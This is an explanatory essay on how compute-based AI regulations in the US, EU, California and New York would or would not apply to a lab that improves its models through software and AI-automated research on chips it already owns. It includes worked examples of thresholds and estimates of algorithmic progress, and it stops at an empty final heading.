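# Compute rules and AI progress on hardware a lab already owns

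## How a lab could improve its AI without buying chips

Compute, or computing power, is the processing capacity that companies use to build and run AI models. It comes from data centres full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors. The leading developers have wanted more of it nearly every year, and the raw computation in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). Governments have tied several AI rules to compute. Some apply when a company buys or exports advanced chips. Others apply when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The event or quantity that makes a rule apply is called its trigger.

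A company with a large installed cluster, meaning the AI chips it already owns or rents and has running, can improve its AI through better software. A big step forward in AI may therefore not need more chips or a bigger training run. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving that software, the gains might come fast, and a rule triggered by a chip purchase or an unusually large run might never apply.

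### Why governments picked chips

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information that can be copied at almost no cost, so it is hard for a government to control who holds them. Chips are easier to control, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons. Their large-scale use for AI is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical object. They are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and the operations they perform. Their supply chain is also narrow, with a small number of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

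Export controls rely on the narrow chip supply chain. Training compute thresholds bring a model or its developer under a rule once training passes a set amount of computation, and they rely on computation being easy to count.

Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of governing AI through compute. They give the example of the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, whose inventors worked with about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. The paper also describes tools that would work on chips already in use, such as monitoring what a data centre is running in ways that protect privacy. A gap in today's triggers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that governing AI through chips is flawed as an approach.

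### What a cluster does all day

An AI company's use of its chips is more complicated than training a model and then running it for customers, and this matters a good deal for compute rules.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it went to the final training runs that produced released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimates are 22.6 and 12.3 percent. Most of the rest is experimental compute, which includes testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released. The estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final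 runs' share of computation is probably somewhat higher.

Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a training run by dividing its FLOP by a chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed that training achieves in practice. On chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, which peak at just under 10^15 operations a second, a run at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need about 94 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour), assuming a realistic fraction of 30 percent. A hundred thousand chips would finish it in 39 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume, it would cost around $190 million, less than 4 percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. A company of that size can therefore do a great deal of computing without any single run reaching the threshold.

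Labs also use compute for inference, which means running a model after training, and much of that serves customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference that earned revenue, so about 40 percent of that spending went to serving customers. The news site Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, cites a similar estimate of 44 percent for OpenAI and uses it to explain why companies do not put all their compute into one giant training run. Pre-training at a hundred times the earlier scale would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company needed those chips for users and experiments.

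Companies also use their own models internally, whether or not they ever release them to the public. This is called internal use or internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which models work as agents inside research pipelines and carry out long tasks rather than answer one-off questions. Internal use is rising steeply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about once a month as of October 2026.

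A lab can expand its research without new hardware by reassigning chips from other uses, such as serving customers or renting capacity to other companies. SpaceX, which now owns an AI developer, was training its Grok 5 model at a site where it was also renting capacity to Anthropic, under an agreement that either side could end on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from its stock-market prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Renting is normal among leading AI companies. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). On the Anthropic figures for 2025, moving every customer-facing chip to research would have raised the research budget by about two-thirds. It would also have eliminated the company's revenue, so smaller shifts seem more likely.

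### Three feedback loops

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off a runaway series of improvements. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill split that idea into three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The loops differ in what AI improves and in how quickly each improvement leads to better AI. The last column of the table is inferred from their description.

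| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | About three months to train a new leading model, much less for changes after training | Possibly nothing |
| Chip technology | Design and research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | Shipments of new chips |
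| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, by robots | Years to build new factories | New plants and far more chips |

In one turn of the software loop, AI systems might propose changes to a training method and pick the most promising. They would then write the code for small experiments, run them on the cluster, watch for failures and read the results. The changes that worked would go into the next model, which would take over the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI R&D automation" to mean handing such steps to AI. It ranges from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that do all the research.

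No step in that sequence requires a factory or a delivery. The longest step is training the new model, and improvements made after training avoid most of that wait. Forethought also expects AI to take over software work before chip work, because software is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own workflows to use as training data. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that people in other firms pass to each other.

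Progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, but even with this feedback loop it may slow again as good ideas get harder to find. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI's own contribution keeps speeding up AI progress with no growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. For that to happen, each doubling of research effort must more than double the results. Forethought puts the odds of self-sustaining acceleration at roughly 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent for all three loops, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. Forethought calls these estimates very rough.

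If the software loop stalls, further progress will require more chips from suppliers and factories, and rules triggered by chip purchases are well placed to catch it. If the loop continues, control rests with whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms. A large but short burst of progress would still put a much more capable model on the same hardware, so a rule that missed it would have failed even without runaway improvement.

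### Five routes to better AI on the same chips

A lab can improve its AI most directly by training more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less training computation to reach a given level of capability, and the Transformer is the classic example of such an improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that algorithmic efficiency has recently grown roughly threefold a year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year from now and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after.

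A lab can also keep training a model that already exists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or grade a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers used this method to turn text predictors into usable assistants. It starts from a model that has already been through the training that takes the most compute.

A lab can also improve its AI with better data. One source is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude in what Anthropic called a distillation campaign. A lab at the frontier has no stronger outside model to copy, but it can use its own models to write, check and filter training data for their successors.

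Developers can also get better answers from the same trained model by using more inference compute on each question. OpenAI's o3, for example, works through a problem at length before answering. On a cluster of fixed size, this leaves fewer chips for the other methods.

Finally, a lab could make its code faster. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training achieves between 15 and 35 percent of a chip's peak speed. Moving a cluster from the bottom of that range to the top would yield 2.3 times as much arithmetic from the same machines. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, which hints at similar gains in the wider market. Better code may explain part of the gap, and newer chips better suited to the work may explain the rest. Faster code is the only one of these routes that makes a training threshold easier to cross,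 since the same cluster performs more operations per day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine the threefold gain in training efficiency with a further threefold gain from improvements after training, which is an informal estimate by Anthropic. Together, these software gains come to about ninefold a year, leaving out the growth in physical computation. But labs made those gains while their clusters were growing, and a bigger cluster runs more and larger experiments, so the ninefold figure does not automatically apply to a lab whose hardware has stopped growing.

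### The argument in four steps

With that background, the case against today's compute rules is short enough to set out in full.

1. Software gains can be large on fixed hardware.
2. AI systems can produce those gains quickly.
3. Current triggers depend on chip purchases and new training runs.
4. So the rules would not apply when they matter most.

Steps 1 to 3 are premises, and each is disputed or only partly true.

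The dispute over whether a lab can make large gains on fixed hardware is mostly about how much compute experiments will need. If new ideas need ever bigger tests, a lab that adds no chips will run short of compute long before it runs short of ideas. Chan and colleagues say such bottlenecks could dampen acceleration, but they still think at least some speed-up is plausible.

The companies clearly intend automation to speed up AI progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making AI that improves AI the company's core business plan. But intentions are weak evidence about results. Chan and colleagues point out that most benchmarks test software engineering, which leaves out much of research, and that high scores may not carry over to real productivity. *23 low-regret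 recommendations for AI policy*, an essay on the Noahpinion blog, similarly finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less clarity about how far automation would accelerate capabilities.

The premise about triggers fits many rules, but some laws already attach duties to a company's size or to models it uses only in-house. The software loop also still requires a training run for each new generation of model, and a lab using a large cluster to train the best model it can may well cross a fixed threshold every time. Activity between runs, such as upgrading a finished model or running thousands of research agents inside the company, can more easily fall outside the rules.

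Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so purchases will keep triggering purchase-based rules for now. The lab that buys nothing is best treated as a test case for whether a rule would detect a jump in capability that came from software.

Even if all three premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion on their own. A lab that crossed a threshold last year may still have duties this year, and if those duties cover later upgrades and internal use, they apply without a new trigger.

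## Checking which rules would apply

The wording of each law determines whether a lab's existing duties continue after it stops buying chips. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP might refer to one long training run or to the total across many short ones. Passing it might require the developer to send a single notice or to report for years. The relevant definitions usually take up only a few pages and are worth reading before deciding that a rule has a gap.

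### A procedure for any compute rule

A rule applies only if it is in force and covers the lab. Some laws cover only companies above a certain revenue, or only models offered in a particular market. If a rule meets both conditions, there are four things to look up.

1. The event that triggers the rule. This could be a chip shipment, the start of a training run, a running total passing a threshold, the release of a model, or simply owning a large cluster.
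2. What goes into the count. If the rule uses an amount of computation, find out whether fine-tuning, synthetic data and failed experiments add to it, and whether the total belongs to a run, a model or a company.
3. When the duty starts. A developer may have to act when it plans a run, when it passes the threshold, or only when it releases the model.
4. Whether later changes trigger the rule again.

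Some rules impose continuing duties, such as a yearly review of safety practices, which cover whatever models a lab has at the time. Others impose duties that recur with each event, such as a report on each new release. A lab that keeps upgrading one model can have many continuing duties and still have nothing new to file in the month the model gets much better, if the upgrade doesn't count as one of those events.

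### Chip export controls

US export controls on advanced chips apply when someone ships chips out of the country, ships them from one foreign country to another, or changes their user or use within a foreign country. A US lab that buys chips for a data centre in Texas does none of these things, so the controls don't apply when the chips arrive or when the lab later finds a better way to use them.

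Compute rules can reach chips that are already running abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, covers overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to such a data centre. If the data centre takes on these customers only after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

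The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster. The rule can therefore be triggered on installed chips by a change of customer but not by a more capable model.

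Two other changes in 2026 are easy to misread. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This changed an applicant's chances of getting a licence but not which exports need one. The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled exports of some models' weights (the numerical values learned in training). The government never enforced the 2025 rule, but older writing on compute governance often treats it as in force.

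### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act covers companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It classifies such a model as having "systemic risk" and requires the developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

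The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these provisions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission's power to fine companies began on 2 August 2026.

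A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers allocate compute before a large run begins, so the guidelines tell them to estimate the total in advance. A hundred thousand H100s, working at 40 percent of their peak speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. A developer with that cluster that waited until it had passed the threshold of 10^25, and then took the full two weeks, could reach nearly 6 × 10^25 before notifying the Commission. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must still track its compute through the model's whole life and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold.

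In the Commission's reading, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities, and all later development by the same company, including retraining, belongs to the same model. The company therefore notifies the Commission once per model, however many upgrades it makes, but it must continuously assess and reduce systemic risk and keep its documentation up to date.

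Companies that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. A lab that keeps improving one of these older models therefore keeps the later deadline, but it must comply straight away if it trains a new model from scratch.

The rule is different when another company does the retraining. The European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute for a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

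A model below the compute threshold still belongs to the Act's systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But unless the Commission adopts further indicators, the duty to notify depends on training compute, so the developer of a very capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission.

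The Act's definition also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A lab might rely on this exclusion for an unreleased successor model that does the lab's research, although the guidelines treat some in-house use as placing a model on the market.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It was still in force in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) examined how the state was implementing it.

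*California SB 53*, as reproduced by AGORA (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

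A company that stops doing large training runs is still a frontier developer, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. It must also send the state regular summaries of any risk assessments it makes of its in-house use. These duties continue even if the developer buys no new hardware and starts no new training runs.

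SB 53 requires a transparency report each time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so an upgrade that stays inside the company requires no report. Developers also have considerable say over which upgrades count, because SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" and instead requires each large developer's framework to describe how the company decides.

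Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches SB 53 on the 10^26 threshold, the rule for adding later training and the trigger for transparency reports. It applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

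The RAISE Act also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, when the model changes owner, or when the information in it changes materially. The items listed in the Act are names, addresses, owners and contact people, so a jump in capability would not by itself require a renewal. However, the office that runs the scheme can ask for more information and add reporting requirements.

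Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law as well, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The revoked executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained two reporting rules based on compute. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so neither rule applies today. They are still useful for comparison, since one could apply to a cluster simply because a company had it.

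The first rule required companies to report "on an ongoing basis" on their training of very capable models. Until officials wrote a fuller definition, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Because the reports covered current and planned training, they could have included upgrades to a finished model, whether or not the company released them.

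The other rule covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The interim definition was a set of machines in one data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Owners had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. A hundred thousand H100s can perform up to 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, just below the threshold, and twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic, well above it. The order did not specify which precision to use, so the owner could have argued that it had nothing to report.

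A cluster report would have shown the government how much hardware a lab had, but a large improvement in the lab's software would not have changed the report.

### What goes into the total

The two thresholds now in force differ by a factor of ten. The rules also differ in what compute developers must count, which can matter nearly as much. New York's counting rule matches California's.

| Computation | Does it add to the EU total? | Does it add to the California and New York total? |
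|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data for training | Yes, including samples the developer throws away | The statutes do not mention it |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | The statutes do not mention it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No, if people only learn lessons from them | The statutes do not mention them |
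| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | The statutes do not mention it |
| Training a separate reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No | The statutes do not mention it |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No | The statutes do not mention them |

Synthetic data can make the EU and California compute totals for the same work very different. In an example from the European Commission, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (a learned numerical value) for each token (a short piece of text), while generating a token takes about two. If the samples are equally long and come from a model of the same size, generating all 100 takes more than three times as much compute as training on the chosen 10. A round of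 retraining that uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to update the model would then add about 8.7 × 10^24 to the EU total. A developer in California could argue that generating data is not part of "fine-tuning" and that only the 2 × 10^24 should be added. The statute does not clearly rule out that reading.

The exclusion for experiments affects much more compute. Denain and Wu estimated that most research compute goes to experiments, so most of the compute a lab uses to improve its models never enters any legal total. The reason for the exclusion is that a discovery about training methods benefits every later model, and it would be hard to say how much of the compute behind it belongs to each one.

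The EU's wording could become hard to apply as AI does more of the research. The guidelines exclude computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Suppose a team of AI agents runs the experiments, reads the results and writes the next training recipe, while humans learn little. Read literally, the exclusion would not apply, and the experiments would count under the general rule, which includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission seems unlikely to have intended this distinction. A lab could reasonably argue that experiments should be treated the same whether humans or AI agents read the results, but the guidelines do not resolve the question.

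### Six months without a purchase

A worked example shows which duties continue and which recur. Suppose a US lab has 100,000 H100s in one US data centre. It sells its main model in the EU, operates in California and New York, and has revenue well above $500 million. It released the model in 2026 after training it with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. From 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027, it buys no chips and starts no large pre-training run.

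Each chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, or 40 percent of its peak. The whole cluster therefore delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that rate:

- 10^25 FLOP takes 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days
- 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days
- 2 × 10^24 FLOP takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours

The 39 days given earlier for a run of 10^26 FLOP assumed that chips reach 30 percent of their peak.

Once a week, the lab retrains its existing model with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Over half a year, these 26 rounds add 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the original training. They take 15 days of cluster time, or 8 percent of the total, and leave the rest for experiments and customers. If the lab did nothing but retrain, it could fit about 314 rounds, or 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, into the same half-year.

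| Rule | At the start | After each weekly retraining | If the lab releases an upgraded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Do not apply | Never apply | Never apply |
| EU AI Act | Applies, and the lab has already notified the Commission | No new notification, but risk duties continue | No new notification, but documentation must be current |
| California SB 53 | Applies | No new transparency report, but the framework and regular summaries continue | New transparency report if the changes are substantial |
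| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force | From 1 January 2027, continuing duties like California's and a first disclosure statement | From 1 January 2027, new transparency report if the changes are substantial |
| 2023 order, training reports | Revoked | Never apply | Never apply |
| 2023 order, cluster reports | Revoked | Never apply | Never apply |

The lab complies with the law throughout. It has to keep assessing its model's risks under the EU rules and following its published framework in California. New York's duties begin a month into the example. But if the lab keeps the upgrades in-house, 26 rounds of retraining don't require it to send a new threshold notice or publish a new transparency report. The New York disclosure statement is due because of the date, and would be due even if the model had not changed. How much regulators learn about the improvement depends almost entirely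 on the continuing duties and how seriously the company takes them.

If the lab had spent 29 days training a new model from scratch with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, it would have had to notify the Commission. The new model would also have been a frontier model in its own right in California, and the lab would have had to publish a transparency report when it released the model. The two approaches have quite different legal results even if they produce equally capable models.

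The rules would also apply differently to another company doing the same weekly retraining. The threshold is a third of the original training compute, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the added compute would pass it in the 26th week. If the Commission adds up successive changes, which the guidelines do not spell out, the outside company would then become the provider of a new model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission. Neither would be true of the original developer after the same retraining. The Commission's reasoning is that the original provider can't foresee the risks of such large changes made by another company. That makes sense for dividing responsibility between companies, but it doesn't help much with detecting rapid progress inside one of them.

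### Staying below a threshold

The example assumed a model that started above both thresholds, as a frontier lab's model usually does. A model that starts between them is a more complicated case.

Suppose the same lab has a model at 6 × 10^25 FLOP and has never trained a larger one. The EU duties apply from the start, but those under California's SB 53 do not. If each weekly round adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total reaches exactly 10^26 after 20 rounds and exceeds it in the 21st, at which point SB 53 applies. It may apply sooner, since a company that planned all 26 rounds at the start arguably "intends to use" enough computing power already. Splitting a long training programme into small rounds therefore doesn't avoid the threshold, as long as each round builds on the last.

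The lab could instead return to the original model every week and try a different method on a fresh copy. Each of the 26 versions would then have a total of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so none would reach 10^26. A model's total includes only the compute used to train it and the models it was built from, so the discarded versions would not count toward the last one's total. The lab would still use as much compute as before, and it could apply what it learned from the earlier versions to the last one. Researchers also have ordinary reasons to work this way, since a clean copy makes it easier to compare methods.

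Better algorithms could also bring a lab's new models below a compute threshold without making them less capable. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a lab could match a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with a new one that takes 5 × 10^25 a year later. The new model would still be above the EU's threshold, but it would not be a frontier model under California's law, whose main safety duties apply to frontier models. The lab would remain a frontier developer because of its earlier work, but its framework, transparency reports and in-house summaries would not have to include the new model. Under the text in AGORA, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

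It is hard to say how often this would happen, since a frontier lab will probably still use more than 10^26 FLOP on its best model. The gap is more likely to matter for smaller models that a lab trains to be cheap to run, or for a company deliberately avoiding the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but it can't change them itself.

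### When a model reasons for longer

None of the training thresholds was designed to measure what a model gains from more inference compute on each question.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the approximation in the European Commission's guidelines. That is below the EU threshold and far below the American ones. The model uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens, and at least 100 times as much to work through a hard problem for 100,000 tokens. The longer reasoning may let it solve problems that it used to fail, but its training compute stays the same.

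Six months of inference on the whole cluster would use about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP at the training rate, more than 100 times what the model's training took. Real inference often uses chips less efficiently, so the actual figure would be lower. None of this compute would count toward the total, because the AI Act's explanatory text refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", and the California and New York statutes refer to training and modification. Compute used by AI agents that run on such a model and spend months on research for the lab would not count either.

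The gap narrows if the lab trains on the results. Suppose it spends 10^25 FLOP generating long chains of reasoning, keeps the best, and trains the same model on them. Under the EU guidelines, all the compute used for generation counts, so the model exceeds the threshold. In California and New York, the compute used to train on those results would count, but the compute used to generate them might not.

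When a frontier lab's main model is already above every threshold, the question is whether letting it reason for longer triggers any new requirements. The EU's continuing duty to assess risk should cover the change. In California, the question would arise only if the company offered the version with the larger reasoning budget to outsiders. It would then have to decide whether that version, which has the same weights, is a "substantially modified version".

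The EU's power to designate models by capability is the best existing way to regulate a model below the compute threshold. To use it, the Commission has to find out how capable the model is, which is difficult if the developer keeps it in-house. Even a public benchmark score can be misleading, because a short test may not show what the model can do when it reasons for hours.

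## Estimating how far software alone could carry a lab

A gap in a compute rule matters only if a lab can get much better AI out of the chips it already has. The leading labs keep adding hardware, so their progress doesn't test this directly. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Researchers therefore have to use past rates of progress and economic models of research to estimate what would happen on a fixed cluster, and their estimates differ widely.

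### How fast algorithms have been improving

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much models have improved, subtract the part that extra training compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. A 2024 study by Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months.

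*The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar figure by a different method. It found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. Among open models, the fall was about threefold a year after adjusting for hardware savings. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also reports a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

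Estimates of the yearly gain from software vary widely with what researchers count. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year if the amount of training data and the model size stay the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates tenfold a year for the whole development process, which includes more than the initial training on text. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to match a capability level others had already reached.

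The last column of the table shows how long a 32-fold gain, or five doublings, would take at each pace.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 7.4 years |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Initial training of language models | About 3-fold | 3.2 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | About 3-fold | 3.2 years |
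| Epoch AI | The whole development process | 10-fold | 1.5 years |
| MIRI | Matching a level already reached | 60-fold | 10 months |

The 60-fold figure is a poor guide to a frontier lab's progress, because such a lab has to reach levels that nobody has reached before. It is a better guide to how quickly other companies could follow. The remaining estimates are closer to what a frontier lab does, but they all come from years when clusters were growing and people did nearly all the research.

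### The return to research

When AI does the research on a fixed cluster, the pace of progress depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe this with the return to research, r, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

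If r is exactly 1, then to double the efficiency of its algorithms, a lab must double the total research it has done, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much work in the same time, so efficiency keeps doubling at a steady rate.

If r is above 1, the workforce doubles at each step while the work less than doubles, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, the work grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows.

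For efficiency to double, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table starts with a first doubling that takes four months, about twice as fast as the recent rate of threefold growth a year.

| Efficiency compared with the start | Months for this doubling, r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
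|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 times | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 8 times | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 16 times | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 32 times | 2.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Total | About 16 | 20 | About 29 |

With 32 times the efficiency, a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP of training takes about 3 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold as well as the American ones. On the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, the training run would shrink from 29 days to less than one. A lab reaches this 32-fold gain in under two and a half years even when its progress is slowing. The two cases differ much more over ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, which take 25 months at r = 1.2 and more than eight years at r = 0.8.

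The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- AI can do every research task, so the lab never has to wait for people.
- Twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work, without duplicating each other.
- An improvement in training efficiency lets the lab run proportionally more AI researchers.
- Experiments never run short of compute, and new models need no time to train.
- r stays constant.

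The last assumption must eventually fail, because at r = 1.2 the doubling times add up to about 37 months, after which the formula gives infinite efficiency. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall towards zero as algorithms approach the physical limits of the hardware, but they see no reason for those limits to lie just above the level of the first AI that can do all the research.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that AI can do every task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. More efficient AI does more research per chip, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that need a person. A lab whose AI becomes more efficient without taking over new tasks could end up with many AI researchers waiting for a few human ones.

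To estimate r, researchers compare growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of people working to improve it. Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They raise these figures to allow for improvements made after training and for new capabilities, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software today. They then lower that range to between 0.5 and 2 for a lab whose hardware has stopped growing.

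That range includes both accelerating progress and progress that fades quickly. With a first doubling of four months, a 32-fold gain would take about 11 months at r = 2 and more than ten years at r = 0.5. The historical data on r can't settle which is more likely, but it makes large software gains plausible.

### A condition with three parts

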